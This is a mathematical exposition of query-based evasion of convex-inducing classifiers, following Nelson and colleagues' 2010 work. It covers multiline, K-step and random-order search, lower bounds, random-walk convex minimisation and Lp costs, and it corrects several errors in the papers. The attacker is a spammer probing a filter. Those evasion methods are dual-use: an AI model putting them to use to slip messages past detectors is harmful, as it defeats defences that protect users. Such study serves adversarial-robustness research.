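If we ignore the rounding, the best K minimises L/K + K, whose derivative, 1 − L/K², is zero at K = √L. A smaller K leads to more confirming phases, each of which checks every direction, while a larger K makes the attacker spend more queries in each dropping phase on a direction it is about to lose. With K = ⌈√L⌉, the total is on the order of L + √L · |W| queries, which is Theorem 5 in the longer 2010 paper.

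### What the square root saves

For D = 100 and L = 10, K is 4 and |W| is 200. The bound is then 10 + (3 + 4 + 1) · 200 = 1,610 queries, only about a fifth fewer than the 2,000 for plain search. Setting K to 2, 3 or 5 gives the same bound.

The guaranteed saving is small because L is small. Plain search multiplies the number of directions by L, while K-step search multiplies it by roughly 2√L + 1. At L = 10 these factors are 10 and, after rounding, 8. For L up to 7, the K-step bound is no better than the plain one. With 200 directions and L = 20, it is about half the plain bound, at 2,020 queries against 4,000. But with a starting ratio of 1,024, L reaches 20 only when ε is about 0.00001, and few spammers care whether their message costs a thousandth of a per cent more than the minimum.

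However, K-step search performs better than its bound. The proof assumes that the ratio doesn't shrink during a dropping phase. With K = 4, the logarithm of the ratio falls by at least a sixteenth in each dropping phase, so the malicious classifier can't force as many of these phases as the proof allows. In the example with 200 directions and L = 10, the worst case begins with two confirming phases of 203 queries each, after which the logarithm is at most four times its target. There can then be 21 dropping phases of five queries each, before a last confirming phase with the 179 remaining directions takes 182 queries. The total is 406 + 105 + 182 = 693, less than half of 1,610. Most of the gain over plain search comes from checking the full set of directions about three times instead of ten.

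### What no method can beat

Nelson and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least max{D, L} queries in the worst case. The result (Theorem 7 in the longer paper) holds for any convex cost, even if the attacker can query points off the search directions. It requires ε < C⁻/C⁺ − 1, since otherwise x⁻ is already good enough and the attacker needs no queries.

Suppose two classifiers would have given the same answers to all the attacker's queries, but no instance is an ε-IMAC for both. The proof relies on the fact that the attacker cannot stop yet, because any instance it returns would be wrong for at least one of them.

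The proof that D queries are needed compares two classifiers, one that flags a large ball and one that flags a much smaller region. The first, f, flags every point that costs less than C⁻ and accepts the rest, so its MAC is C⁻. Suppose the attacker submits fewer than D queries and gets the answers from f. The second classifier, g, flags the smallest region those answers allow, which is the convex hull of the queries that f flagged and the ball of size C⁺ that the attacker already knows is flagged.

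Both classifiers give the same answers to the queries. By construction, g's flagged region contains every query that f flagged. That region also lies inside the ball that f flags, so g accepts every query that f accepted.

Yet g has a MAC of only C⁺. Any set of fewer than D points in D-dimensional space lies in a flat slice, just as two points in three dimensions lie in a plane. Whether the target instance is in the slice or to one side of it, the small ball around the target extends into a side where the attacker has no flagged query. At the ball's farthest point from the slice on that side, g's flagged region ends at cost C⁺, and accepted points begin immediately beyond it.

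Any ε-IMAC for g therefore has cost at most (1 + ε) · C⁺, which is less than C⁻. Any ε-IMAC for f has cost at least C⁻, so the two classifiers have no ε-IMAC in common. The argument also works with exactly D queries, because D points still fit in a flat slice. The attacker therefore needs at least D + 1 queries.

At least L queries are needed because a classifier can limit how much each answer narrows the cost bounds. It flags a query if the query's cost is at most the geometric mean of the current upper and lower bounds, and accepts it otherwise. A flagged query can then raise the lower bound only as far as the geometric mean, and an accepted query can lower the upper bound only that far. Each query therefore leaves the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound at no less than the square root of its previous value, so the ratio is still above 1 + ε after fewer than L queries.

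All the answers are then consistent with two cost balls, one whose size is the current lower bound and one containing every point that costs less than the current upper bound. Both balls are convex, so either could be the flagged region. Their MACs differ by a factor of more than 1 + ε, so again they share no ε-IMAC. Binary search is optimal along a single ray, and this construction extends that result to queries anywhere in the space.

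Theorem 6 gives the corresponding result for additive accuracy. The flat-slice argument is unchanged, and in the other construction the classifier compares each query with the arithmetic mean of the bounds. The minimum number of queries is then the larger of D and the number of steps in an additive binary search.

Since max{D, L} is at least half of D + L, Nelson and colleagues conclude that K-step search, which needs L + √L · D queries up to a constant factor, is close to the best possible. In the example, though, 100 and 1,610 are far apart.

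Under L1 cost, comparing f and g improves the lower bound to 2D queries when ε is at most 1. Before stopping against f, the attacker has to establish that the whole ball of size C⁻/(1 + ε) is flagged, including its 2D corners. For each corner, it needs a flagged query that reaches at least as far as the corner in the corner's direction. Without one, g's flagged region stops short of that corner, and the attacker could have found a lower-cost accepted point there. One query cannot do this for two corners, because its changes to two features would each cost at least C⁻/(1 + ε), which is at least half of C⁻. Its total cost would then be at least C⁻, and f would accept it. For 100 features, the attacker therefore needs at least 200 queries.

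### Going through the directions in random order

An attacker can get close to 200 because the classifier it faces does not change, whereas the malicious classifier in the proof of the K-step bound chooses its answers as the queries arrive. Choosing answers this way gives no advantage against an attacker with a predictable order, because some fixed flagged region would produce exactly the same answers. (The 2D rays can leave the flagged region at any set of costs, because the convex hull of their end points is a region they leave at exactly those costs.) But no fixed region can be the worst one for every order, so the attacker shuffles the directions first.

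The search then goes through them once:

1. Query the next direction at cost C⁻/(1 + ε), where C⁻ is the cost of the best accepted instance so far.
2. If the classifier flags the point, never query this direction again.
3. If the classifier accepts the point, run a binary search along this direction alone, between C⁺ and the cost just tested, until the two bounds are within a factor of 1 + ε. The lowest accepted cost becomes the new C⁻.
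4. After the last direction, return the best accepted instance.

The search always finds an ε-IMAC, whatever order it tries the directions in. If the classifier flags a direction at cost C⁻/(1 + ε), then by convexity it also flags that direction at every lower cost, and C⁻ can only fall afterwards. If a direction leads to a binary search, that search ends with a flagged point whose cost is at least C⁻/(1 + ε), where C⁻ is the new value it produced. When the multiline search ends, all 2D corners of the ball of size C⁻/(1 + ε) are therefore flagged. By the vertex lemma, that size is a lower bound on the MAC, so the attacker's best instance costs at most 1 + ε times the MAC.

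The number of binary searches is small because only a new shortest ray can cause one. After the attacker has dealt with a direction, C⁻/(1 + ε) is no greater than the cost at which that ray leaves the flagged region. If the classifier then accepts a later direction at C⁻/(1 + ε), that direction's ray must be shorter than all the rays before it. (If two rays leave at exactly the same cost, they can cause a second search only when the classifier flags the end point of the first and accepts that of the second, and that ray then counts as the shorter.)

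In a random order, the i-th ray is the shortest of the first i with probability at most 1/i. The expected number of binary searches is therefore at most

H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(2D),

which is the harmonic number of 2D. Textbooks on algorithms know this sum from the hiring problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and hires each one who is better than all the previous ones. With one test for each direction and at most L steps for each binary search, the expected number of queries is at most 2D + L · H.

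For 200 directions, H is about 5.88, so the attacker expects to need at most 200 + 58.8, or about 259 queries. The total varies little from run to run because the number of new shortest rays has a standard deviation of only about 2. A run with ten binary searches, about two standard deviations above the average, would take 300 queries. In the worst order, each ray is shorter than the last and the limit is 2,200 queries, but when all the rays have different lengths, the chance of that order is one in 200 factorial.

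Neither of the 2010 papers by Nelson and colleagues considers a random order. These are the counts for 100 features:

| Method | Number of queries | L = 10 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiline search, worst case | 2D · L | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| K-step search, proved bound | L + (⌈L/K⌉ + K + 1) · 2D | 1,610 | 2,020 |
| Random order, bound on the average | 2D + L · H | 259 | 318 |
| Minimum for any convex cost | max{D, L} | 100 | 100 |
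| Minimum for L1 cost, ε ≤ 1 | max{2D, L} | 200 | 200 |

The third row is an average over shuffles and the first two are guarantees for every run, so they are not quite comparable. But the average holds for every fixed convex flagged region, including the one an enemy would choose in advance. The minimum of 200 also applies to the random-order search, because that search always returns a correct answer and so cannot stop early against f. Against that round region it takes exactly 200 queries, since every test at C⁻/(1 + ε) comes back flagged, while plain search takes 2,000.

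With more features, the binary searches make up an even smaller share of the queries. For D = 10,000 and L = 10, the random-order search needs at most about 20,105 queries on average, while the K-step bound is 160,010. There is little to gain with very few features. In the two-dimensional example, 2D + L · H is about 14.4, and plain search happened to need only 8 queries.

The advantage of searching directions in random order disappears if the classifier can respond to that order. A detector that retrains during the attack could in principle make each new direction look better than the last. The theory already assumes that the classifier does not retrain, so the random-order search needs no further assumption.

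### Linear classifiers

All these methods also apply to linear classifiers. Lowd and Meek's algorithm first finds two points between x⁻ and the target instance, one on each side of the boundary. It then estimates the slope of the boundary with one line search per feature. Nelson and colleagues say this takes on the order of L · D queries, and they present K-step search as an improvement because it takes on the order of L + √L · D.

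The improvement holds for large L, but these expressions leave out constant factors. If the factor for the older method were 1, it would take about 1,000 queries for D = 100 and L = 10, which is fewer than the 1,610 that the K-step theorem guarantees but more than the 693 that K-step search can actually need. At realistic values of L, the growth rates alone do not determine which method needs fewer queries.

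The longer of the 2010 papers also proposes a shortcut for linear classifiers, which the conference paper does not contain. Nelson and colleagues claim that the attacker can discard up to half of the search directions before it starts, by looking at its accepted instance x⁻. For each feature in which x⁻ differs from the target, the attacker keeps only the direction that leads towards x⁻. If x⁻ has more of some word than the target does, for instance, the attacker never tries removing that word. (In the printed procedure, Algorithm 3, the two branches of the test are the wrong way round, so that it would keep both directions for exactly the features where it should keep one.)

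A two-feature example shows that the claim is false. Let the classifier flag every point where 10x₁ + x₂ is below 1. The target instance is (0, 0) and both weights in the cost are 1. The attacker starts with x⁻ = (−1, 20), which the classifier accepts because −10 + 20 = 10. Since the first coordinate of x⁻ is negative and the second is positive, the shortcut keeps −e₁ and +e₂.

The lowest-cost escape is along +e₁, where the attacker reaches the boundary at a cost of 0.1, but the shortcut has discarded that direction. The ray along −e₁ never leaves the flagged region, and the ray along +e₂ leaves it at a cost of 1. The attacker therefore ends up with a cost ten times the MAC, and replacing 10 with a larger number can make this factor arbitrarily large.

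The attacker also cannot detect the mistake. When the classifier flags both remaining directions at a cost of, say, 0.5, the attacker records 0.5 as a lower bound on the MAC, though the true MAC is 0.1. The bound is invalid because the vertex lemma requires checking all the corners of the ball, and the attacker has checked only half of them. With ε = 0.1, the attacker would finish with a cost between 1 and 1.1 and wrongly conclude that this is within 10 per cent of the minimum.

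The claim has some basis. At least half of the 2D rays never leave the flagged region of a linear classifier, because increasing a feature and decreasing it cannot both lead towards the boundary. The sign of the classifier's weight for that feature determines which one does. An accepted x⁻ shows only that its changes, taken together, lead across the boundary. Some of them may lead away from it, as the change in x₁ does in the example, where the large change in x₂ outweighs it.

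A weaker shortcut is sound, which is to drop −e_d once the classifier has accepted a point along +e_d. The accepted region of a linear classifier is also convex, so if the classifier accepted points in both directions, it would have to accept the target between them too. This saves little in the random-order search, where the attacker can expect to find an accepted point along only about six of the 200 directions.

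An attacker who already knows the signs of the weights can safely discard half of the directions. For example, a spammer may know roughly which words a filter counts as innocent. With 100 directions instead of 200 and L = 10, plain search needs at most 1,000 queries, and the random-order search needs at most about 152 on average.

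## What changes when the accepted region is the convex one?

Suppose a filter with two features accepts a message only if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 and |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 1. The accepted region is a diagonal strip whose near edge faces the target instance at (0, 0). With both weights equal to 1, the MAC under L1 cost is 2, which the attacker can achieve at (1, 1). But neither axis meets the strip, because if the attacker changes only one feature, by t, the first condition requires t to be at least 2 and the second requires it to be at most 1.

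Multiline search fails on this filter without warning. Starting from the accepted instance (8, 8), with bounds of 1 and 16 and ε = 0.1, it tests costs of 4, 8, 11.3, 13.5 and 14.7. The filter flags all four corners at each cost, so the search raises its lower bound each time. It then returns (8, 8) as within 10 per cent of the minimum cost, although that instance costs eight times the MAC.

When the accepted region is convex, the lower bounds are wrong because the vertex lemma needs a convex flagged region. The attacker also learns much less from flagged answers. If the classifier accepts a and flags p, the attacker can infer that the ray from a through p stays flagged beyond p, but it would need a great many such rays to cover a cost ball.

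A binary search along the line from the target to (8, 8) would find (1, 1), which is good enough only if the features have equal weights. If the second feature has a weight of 3, the MAC is 3, at (1.5, 0.5), but the line search still ends at (1, 1), where the cost is now 4. To do better, the attacker has to move sideways within the accepted region. The task is then convex minimisation, which means finding the lowest value of a convex function (the cost) on a convex set. Standard methods solve this quickly for a known set, but the attacker knows the set only through membership queries.

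### Cutting away the expensive part

Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method from *Solving Convex Programs by Random Walks* (Bertsimas and Vempala, 2004). Its main routine, IntersectSearch, takes a cost C and determines, with high probability, whether the accepted region contains a point with cost C or less.

Let R be the cost of the attacker's accepted instance x⁻. The attacker starts with the set P of all accepted points within a distance of 2R from x⁻. This set includes every accepted point that costs less than R, because the target is at a distance of R from x⁻ and any such point is less than R from the target. The routine then repeats these steps:

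1. Draw 2N points at random, spread evenly over P.
2. If one of them costs C or less, stop. C is an upper bound on the MAC.
3. Average N of the points to get z, an estimate of the centroid (the balance point) of P.
4. Cut P in two along a flat surface through z and discard the side on which every point costs more than z.
5. From the other N points, keep those that lie in the remaining part of P, and use them to start the next round.

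After T cuts without success, the attacker concludes that C is a lower bound.

The direction of the cut comes from a subgradient of the cost at z, a vector h such that A(x) ≥ A(z) + h · (x − z) for every point x. Where the cost is smooth, h is the gradient. The attacker keeps the points with h · x ≤ h · z, because h · (x − z) is positive at every other point, so those points all cost more than z. For L1 cost, component d of h is c_d if z_d is above the target's value and −c_d if it is below. The attacker knows its own cost function, so computing the cut takes no queries.

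Cutting P through its centroid guarantees progress because a flat cut through the exact centroid of any convex body, in any number of dimensions, leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, about 63 per cent, on either side. Bertsimas and Vempala show that a cut through an estimated centroid leaves at most two thirds of the volume with high probability, provided that N is on the order of D and P is reasonably round.

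The printed routine checks the cost of the random points, but it should also check the cost of z. Because z is an average of accepted points and the accepted region is convex, the attacker knows without a query that z is accepted. If z has cost at most C, the search has already succeeded, and a cut through z could discard other accepted points with cost at most C.

In the strip example with equal weights, P runs from a cost of 2 to a cost of 48. The subgradient is (1, 1) everywhere in P, so each cut goes straight across the strip and halves it. The exact centroids have costs of 25, 13.5, 7.75, 4.88 and 3.44, so for C = 4 the search succeeds after four cuts. It may well succeed sooner, because one of the random points may already have a cost below 4.

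### Random points in an unseen region

The attacker draws the random points using a random walk called hit-and-run. At each step, it picks a random direction and takes the line in that direction through its current position in P. Because P is convex, the part of the line inside P is a single interval, and the attacker moves to a random point of that interval.

The attacker starts with a stretch of the line that is certain to extend past P on both sides and picks a random point on it, without first locating the ends of the interval. If the classifier flags that point, the attacker shortens the stretch to end there and picks again. This removes none of the interval, because everything beyond the flagged point is also outside P. Each step of the walk takes only a few queries. Nelson and colleagues cite a proof by Lovász and Vempala that the walker's position is close to evenly distributed after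 on the order of D³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The two 2010 papers differ on this step. The conference paper by Nelson and colleagues extends the line in both directions, as described here, while the longer paper extends it only forwards. A forward-only walk visits the edges too often. On an interval of length 1, it would spend about 41 per cent of its time in the two outermost tenths, compared with 20 per cent for an even spread.

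Hit-and-run also works badly in a long, thin region. Suppose P is 1,000 units long in one direction and 1 unit wide in the other 99. A random direction hardly ever points along the length, so a line in that direction leaves P through a side almost at once, and each step moves the walk at most about one unit lengthwise. At that step size, a random walk needs about a million steps to cover 1,000 units.

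The attacker therefore has to make P round, by stretching some directions and shrinking others until it is about equally wide in all of them. A procedure by Lovász and Vempala does this for the initial set with on the order of D⁴ queries. After that, the attacker gets the same effect by building each random direction from the points it has kept. If those points are spread out along one direction, the directions it builds from them will tend to point that way too. (It should subtract the points' average first, which the printed algorithm omits.)

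The attacker draws 2N points but uses only N of them to place the cut. Because the cut depends on those N points, they would be a biased sample of the set that remains. The other N points did not affect the cut, so those that fall inside the smaller set are still evenly spread over it.

### When can the attacker stop?

Random sampling cannot detect every overlap between the accepted region and a cost ball. If the two only just touch, their intersection has no volume, and a random point will practically never land in it. Each test therefore needs a margin δ. It either finds an accepted instance with cost at most C or returns C/(1 + δ) as a lower bound on the MAC.

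Even with a margin, the overlap could be extremely thin if the accepted region were thin. Nelson and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the accepted region contains a small ball. In the conference paper, the ball has radius r, measured in units of cost, and is centred on x⁻. In the longer paper, the ball can be anywhere in the region. With the centred version, one can calculate how many cuts the attacker needs.

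Suppose there is an accepted instance x* with a cost below C/(1 + δ). By convexity, the classifier also accepts every point on the segments from x* to the small ball. These segments form a cone with its tip at x*, and the points near the tip are cheap. At a fraction λ of the way from x* to the ball, the cone contains a ball of radius λr. No point in the original ball costs more than 2R, so no point in the shrunken one costs more than C/(1 + δ) + 2λR. This is at most C if the attacker sets

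λ = δ · C / (2R · (1 + δ)).

The accepted points that cost at most C therefore fill at least a ball of radius λr. P fits inside a ball of radius 2R, so the smaller ball takes up at least a share (λr/2R)^D of P's volume. No cut removes any of it, because each cut removes only points that cost more than z, and z costs more than C. But each cut leaves at most two thirds of the volume, so x* cannot exist if the attacker has found nothing after

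T = D · log(2R/(λr)) / log(3/2) = D · log( 4R² · (1 + δ) / (δ · C · r) ) / log(3/2)

cuts. The accuracy appears only inside the logarithm. With D = 100, r = R/100, C = R/10 and δ = 0.03, T is about 2,900, and a δ ten times smaller adds about 560 cuts.

Nelson and colleagues give the number of cuts as on the order of D · log(R/r), with no ε. That expression comes from comparing P with the ball around x⁻, but the attacker is looking for the much smaller ball near x*. In the example, it would give about 1,100 cuts, and an attacker who stopped then could miss an accepted instance with low enough cost. The total order of growth stays the same because it leaves out logarithms.

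Under L1 cost, the attacker can find a suitable r by itself. It queries the 2D corners of a small L1 ball around x⁻. If the classifier accepts them all, the vertex lemma, applied to the accepted region, shows that the whole ball is accepted. If the classifier flags any corner, the attacker tries a smaller ball.

Strictly speaking, the method is not an efficient search, which would need a query count polynomial in D and L. The number of cuts also depends on log(R/r), which can be arbitrarily large. Some dependence on r is unavoidable, because a very thin accepted region can point in so many directions that a few yes-or-no answers cannot tell them apart.

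### Counting the queries

Ignoring logarithmic factors, one call of IntersectSearch makes on the order of D cuts, each cut needs on the order of D random points, and each point needs on the order of D³ steps of the walk. Multiplying these gives the number of queries, which Nelson and colleagues write as O*(D⁵), where the asterisk means that logarithmic factors are omitted. Making the set round takes D⁴ queries and happens only once, so it does not change the order of the total.

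For 100 features, D⁵ is 10¹⁰, and the factors it leaves out raise the number of queries further. With 2,900 cuts, 200 points per cut and a million steps per point, a single call takes about 580 billion queries, even at one query per step. At a thousand queries a second, that is about 18 years. The method is polynomial, but it is too slow for a spammer to use on a filter with 100 features.

The attacker still has to find the right C. The outer routine, SetSearch, does this with the usual binary search on cost, calling IntersectSearch at each step. With δ at about a third of ε, the search takes about two steps more than L, because the margin makes each new lower bound slightly weaker.

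Each time IntersectSearch finds an accepted instance, SetSearch saves work by continuing from the reduced set and the random points in it. If the instance was found at cost C, all later tests are at lower costs. Every cut so far went through a point that costs more than C and removed only points that cost even more, so the cuts remain valid.

After a failure, the next test is at a higher cost C′, and some recent cuts may have removed points that cost less than C′. SetSearch therefore returns to the set it had after its last success. It could keep a little more, since the cuts through points that cost more than C′ are still valid.

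The attacker can do without the binary search and its repeated calls. It makes one long series of cuts, with no fixed C, and records the lowest-cost accepted point it has seen, including the centroids. By the same cone argument, the accepted instances with cost at most (1 + ε) times the MAC contain a small ball. After enough cuts, the remaining set is smaller than that ball, so some cut must have removed one of these instances. That cut removed only points with a higher cost than its centroid z, so z has a lower cost than an ε-IMAC. Since z is also accepted, it is an ε-IMAC itself. This is the standard argument for the centre-of-gravity method in convex optimisation.

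### Every convex cost, but not p below 1

The method uses the cost function only to compute the cost of a point and a subgradient, so the same search works for every Lp cost with p ≥ 1 and for any other convex cost whose subgradients the attacker can compute. Take a target at (0, 0), equal weights and a cut through the point (3, 4). The subgradient is (1, 1) under L1 cost, (0.6, 0.8) under L2 cost and (0, 1) under L∞ cost. Changing the cost function changes only the angle of the cut, and the query count remains on the order of D⁵. When the flagged region is convex instead, any method can need exponentially many queries under L2 cost.

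For p below 1, the cost is not convex, so a cut can discard points with a lower cost than the point it passes through. For example, with equal weights and p = ½, the point (½, ½) has cost 2. A cut through it perpendicular to the gradient keeps the points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and discards (1.5, 0), which has a cost of only 1.5.

Nelson and colleagues say that minimising such a cost on a convex set "is generally a hard problem", but they give no proof. They also don't say whether they mean that it takes many queries or that it takes a long time to compute even when the set is completely known.

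The number of queries alone can be prohibitive. In one example, the D features form m = D/2 pairs, the target is at zero, and all weights equal 1. The only points considered are those with no negative features in which each pair sums to at least 1. For p below 1, the lowest-cost points have a 1 on one feature of each pair and a 0 on the other, since an even split has a higher cost. There are 2^m such points.

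Let the classifier f apply one further test for each lowest-cost point v, and accept only points that pass every test. A point x passes the test for v if the features that are zero in v add up to at least ½ in x. Each v fails its own test, so f flags all the lowest-cost points. A second classifier, g, is the same as f but omits the test for one v, so it accepts that v. Both accepted regions are convex because every test is a linear inequality.

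A query can distinguish f from g only if it fails the test for v and passes all the others. No query can fail the tests for two different minimum-cost points v and w. These points differ in at least one pair, and one feature of that pair counts towards the sum for v and the other towards the sum for w, so the two sums add up to at least 1 and cannot both be below ½. Each query can therefore rule out at most one of the 2^m possible versions of g.

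With D = 100 and p = ½, the point v costs 50² = 2,500. The cheapest instance that f accepts splits one pair evenly and costs about 2,542, which is 1.7 per cent more. For ε = 0.01, an attacker facing f therefore needs 2⁵⁰ queries, or about 10¹⁵, to be sure that no cheaper instance exists. The difficulty comes entirely from having to learn about the classifier through queries, since someone who could read its rules would see the answer immediately. The example works only for small ε, because the relative gap between the two costs shrinks as D grows.

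### From D⁵ to D²

Later research has greatly reduced the number of queries needed for convex costs. In *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*, Lee, Sidford and Vempala (2017) minimise a convex function on a convex set with on the order of D² membership queries, again up to logarithmic factors. The required accuracy affects only those factors. Like the conference paper, they assume that the attacker knows a small ball inside the set and a large ball that contains the set.

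Their method does not draw random points from the accepted region. It keeps an explicit set of candidates and repeatedly picks a central one. If the classifier accepts the candidate, the attacker can cut with a subgradient of the cost, as before. If the classifier flags it, the attacker needs a different cut, a flat surface with the flagged candidate on one side and the accepted region on the other. Lee and colleagues' main contribution is a cheap way to find this surface:

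1. Take a random point d close to x⁻ and measure how far one can travel from d, parallel to the line from x⁻ to the flagged candidate, before leaving the accepted region. A binary search with membership queries finds this distance.
2. Shift d slightly in one feature and measure again. The difference between the two distances gives the slope of the boundary in that feature.
3. Repeat this for all D features and combine the slopes into one flat surface.

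This works because the measured distance is a concave function of d, and such a function is almost linear in nearly every sufficiently small box. The slopes would be unreliable at a sharp edge of the accepted region, but a randomly placed box seldom straddles one. Finding each surface takes 2D binary searches, so its query count grows roughly in proportion to D. An existing cutting method by Lee, Sidford and Wong needs on the order of D such surfaces, so the total query count grows roughly as D².

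Two adjustments turn the result into an evasion attack. First, the method returns a point that is close to the accepted region but may be outside it, so the attacker moves the point slightly towards x⁻. If the point is within η of the accepted region, convexity guarantees that moving it a fraction η/(r + η) of the way is enough. Second, the method succeeds only with constant probability, so the attacker can run it several times and keep the lowest-cost accepted instance, which is near-optimal if any run succeeded.

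Lee and colleagues also give the earlier counts. The original reduction, by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, appears to take at least D¹⁰ queries. Simulated annealing, which draws random points from a distribution that gradually concentrates on the cheap ones, brought the count down to D^4.5. For 100 features, the orders of magnitude are:

| Method | Order of growth | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver | D¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
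| Bertsimas and Vempala | D⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Simulated annealing | D^4.5 | 10⁹ |
| Lee and colleagues | D² | 10⁴ |

The last figure is less practical than it looks, because the logarithms are large here too. The proof requires measuring distances to an accuracy of order η⁶/(D^3.5 · κ⁶), where κ is R/r and η is now the accuracy of the surface. With η = 0.001, κ = 100 and D = 100, that is about 10⁻³⁷, so each binary search takes about 123 queries and one surface takes about 25,000. If the search needs around 2,000 surfaces, the total is about 50 million queries. Double-precision numbers, which carry 53 binary digits, could not represent the required differences. An attacker might get by with much less accuracy than the proof requires, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

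The reduction in computing time is just as large. In the older method, each step of the walk combines about D stored points with D features each, which takes D² operations. The walk has D⁵ steps, so the total is D⁷ operations, or 10¹⁴ for 100 features. Lee and colleagues' method needs on the order of D³ operations, or 10⁶, in addition to the queries.

The query count can also grow only linearly with D, but it then depends much more strongly on accuracy. *Efficient Projection-Free Online Convex Optimization with Membership Oracle* (2021) gives a bound of order D · κ²/ε² for general convex functions and D · κ/√ε for smooth ones, where ε is an additive error. With D = 100, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bounds are 10¹⁰ and 10⁵. Neither meets the standard for an efficient search, because both grow with a power of 1/ε. An attacker with a smooth cost function, such as squared L2 distance, might still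 accept this dependence to get a low count at moderate accuracy.

How much further the query count could fall is less clear. Lee and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that their conversions between query types are optimal in their dependence on D, up to logarithms. For L2 cost, a counting argument gives a minimum number of queries. Suppose a linear classifier accepts everything beyond a boundary at distance 1 from the target. Every ε-IMAC then lies within a certain angle of the shortest route to the boundary, about 8 degrees for ε = 0.01. Two boundaries whose shortest routes are more than twice that angle apart have no ε-IMAC in common.

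In 100 dimensions, more than 2¹⁸⁰ such boundaries can fit, all consistent with the same distant x⁻. Each query has two possible answers, so an attacker that always succeeds needs more than 180 queries to tell the boundaries apart. In D dimensions, this minimum grows in proportion to D · log(1/ε) when ε is small, which is roughly a factor of D below the D² of Lee and colleagues.

Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker that does not know which region is convex can run both searches and use the lower-cost accepted instance. But it must keep the two searches' lower bounds separate. In the strip example, multiline search would return a lower bound of 14.7 when the MAC is 2. If the attacker used this bound in the other search, it would never check the costs where the best instances are.

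## How well does multiline search do under other Lp costs?

The search for a convex accepted region works the same way for every Lp cost with p ≥ 1. Multiline search, which needs a convex flagged region, depends much more on the cost function. With 100 features and the usual 200 single-feature directions, it can get as close to the MAC as the attacker wants under L1 cost. Under L2 cost it guarantees only an instance whose cost is within a factor of about 10 of the MAC, and under L∞ cost the factor is about 100. Other search directions can improve both factors.

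### What flagged answers prove

If the classifier flags the point at cost C⁺ in every search direction, it must also flag the convex hull of those points, because the flagged region is convex. The queries don't show whether points outside the hull are flagged, so the lower bound they give on the MAC is the size of the largest cost ball inside the hull, which Nelson and colleagues call C†. Under L1 cost, the hull of the 2D corners is the cost ball itself, so C† equals C⁺. Under L2 cost, a ball of size C⁺ extends past the hull between the corners, so C† is smaller.

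The attacker can stop once C⁻/C† is at most 1 + ε. Nelson and colleagues split this ratio into two factors:

(C⁻/C⁺) · (C⁺/C†) ≤ 1 + ε

Binary search can bring the first factor as close to 1 as the attacker likes. The second factor, the loss, depends only on the cost function and the search directions, so more search steps don't reduce it. If the loss is 1 + β, the attacker runs multiline search to a stricter accuracy α, chosen so that (1 + α)(1 + β) = 1 + ε. This works whenever β < ε (Lemma 9 in the longer 2010 paper). The attacker can still drop flagged directions, because the argument for dropping them uses only segments that start at the target instance.

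(The lemma describes the query count as polynomial in the number of directions and in L for accuracy ε. The search actually takes the number of steps for accuracy α, which grows without limit as β approaches ε, though only by three or four steps each time α becomes ten times smaller.)

In the earlier two-feature example, the nearest sides of the flagged region are at x₁ = 3 and x₁ + x₂ = 4.5. Under L∞ cost, the minimum-cost way out is the diagonal step to (2.25, 2.25), so the MAC is 2.25. A single-feature search that starts from (8, 8) and a lower bound of 1, with a binary-search accuracy of 0.1, ends at (3.02, 0) with C⁺ = 2.83. This C⁺ is not a valid lower bound because it is above the MAC. The diamond with corners at 2.83 contains an L∞ ball of radius only 1.41, so the attacker can be sure only that the cost of 3.02 is within a factor of 2.13 of the minimum, although the true factor is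 1.34.

The attacker can do slightly better by using all the flagged points, since the classifier flagged points further out than 2.83 in three of the directions. The convex hull of all the flagged points contains an L∞ ball of size 1.60, which lowers the guaranteed factor to 1.89.

### Single-feature directions lose nothing when p is at most 1

When p is below 1, spreading a change over several features raises its cost. For p = ½, changing one feature by 8 costs 8, while changing two features by 4 each costs (√4 + √4)² = 16. This kind of cost might suit an attacker if each additional altered field made a message look more suspicious.

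The attacker can deal with weights by changing units. If it measures feature d in units of c_d^(−1/p), the weighted cost becomes an unweighted one, and rescaling features keeps a convex region convex. (With the weights outside the power, as in the formula used so far, they all tend to 1 as p grows and disappear from L∞ cost. The formula in Nelson's thesis keeps them.)

With equal weights, take any instance whose Lp cost is at most 1 for some p below 1. None of its changes exceeds 1, and a number between 0 and 1 does not get smaller when one raises it to a power below 1. So |Δ_d| ≤ |Δ_d|^p for every feature, and adding these up gives

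Σ |Δ_d| ≤ Σ |Δ_d|^p ≤ 1.

When p is below 1, an instance with Lp cost at most 1 also has L1 cost at most 1. By scaling, the Lp ball of any size lies inside the L1 ball of the same size, and the two balls share their 2D corners. If the flagged region is convex and contains these corners, it contains the whole L1 ball and therefore the Lp ball. The loss is 1, and multiline search reaches any accuracy with the same number of queries as under L1 cost. If the accepted region is convex instead, a cost with p below 1 can require exponentially many queries.

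Nelson and colleagues leave open whether fewer than 2D search directions would be enough for p below 1. Fewer are not enough when ε is at most 1. Suppose the classifier flags exactly the points whose L1 cost is below C⁻. Its MAC is also C⁻ for every p below 1, because the corners of the flagged region are the lowest-cost accepted points. As under L1 cost, the attacker needs a separate flagged query for each of the 2D single-feature directions. All queries along one ray change the features in the same proportions, so a single search direction cannot provide the flagged queries needed for two of these directions.

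### What they lose when p is above 1

For p above 1, spreading a change makes it cheaper. The diamond with corners at cost C⁺ is then weakest in the middle of its faces, where every feature changes by C⁺/D. The Lp cost of such a point is

( D · (C⁺/D)^p )^(1/p) = C⁺ / D^((p−1)/p).

For a fixed total change, an even split minimises the Lp cost, so no other point on the face has a lower cost. This value is therefore C†, and the loss is D^((p−1)/p), as Lemma 8 states. For a detector with 100 features, the loss is √D = 10 under L2 cost and D = 100 under L∞ cost. By Corollary 11, multiline search with 2D directions works for every ε above D^((p−1)/p) − 1, so with 100 features and L2 cost, ε has to be above 9.

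The loss is smaller for costs close to L1. With 100 features, it is 4.64 for p = 1.5 and 1.52 for p = 1.1. However, the attacker can guarantee a cost within 10 per cent of the minimum only if p is below about 1.02.

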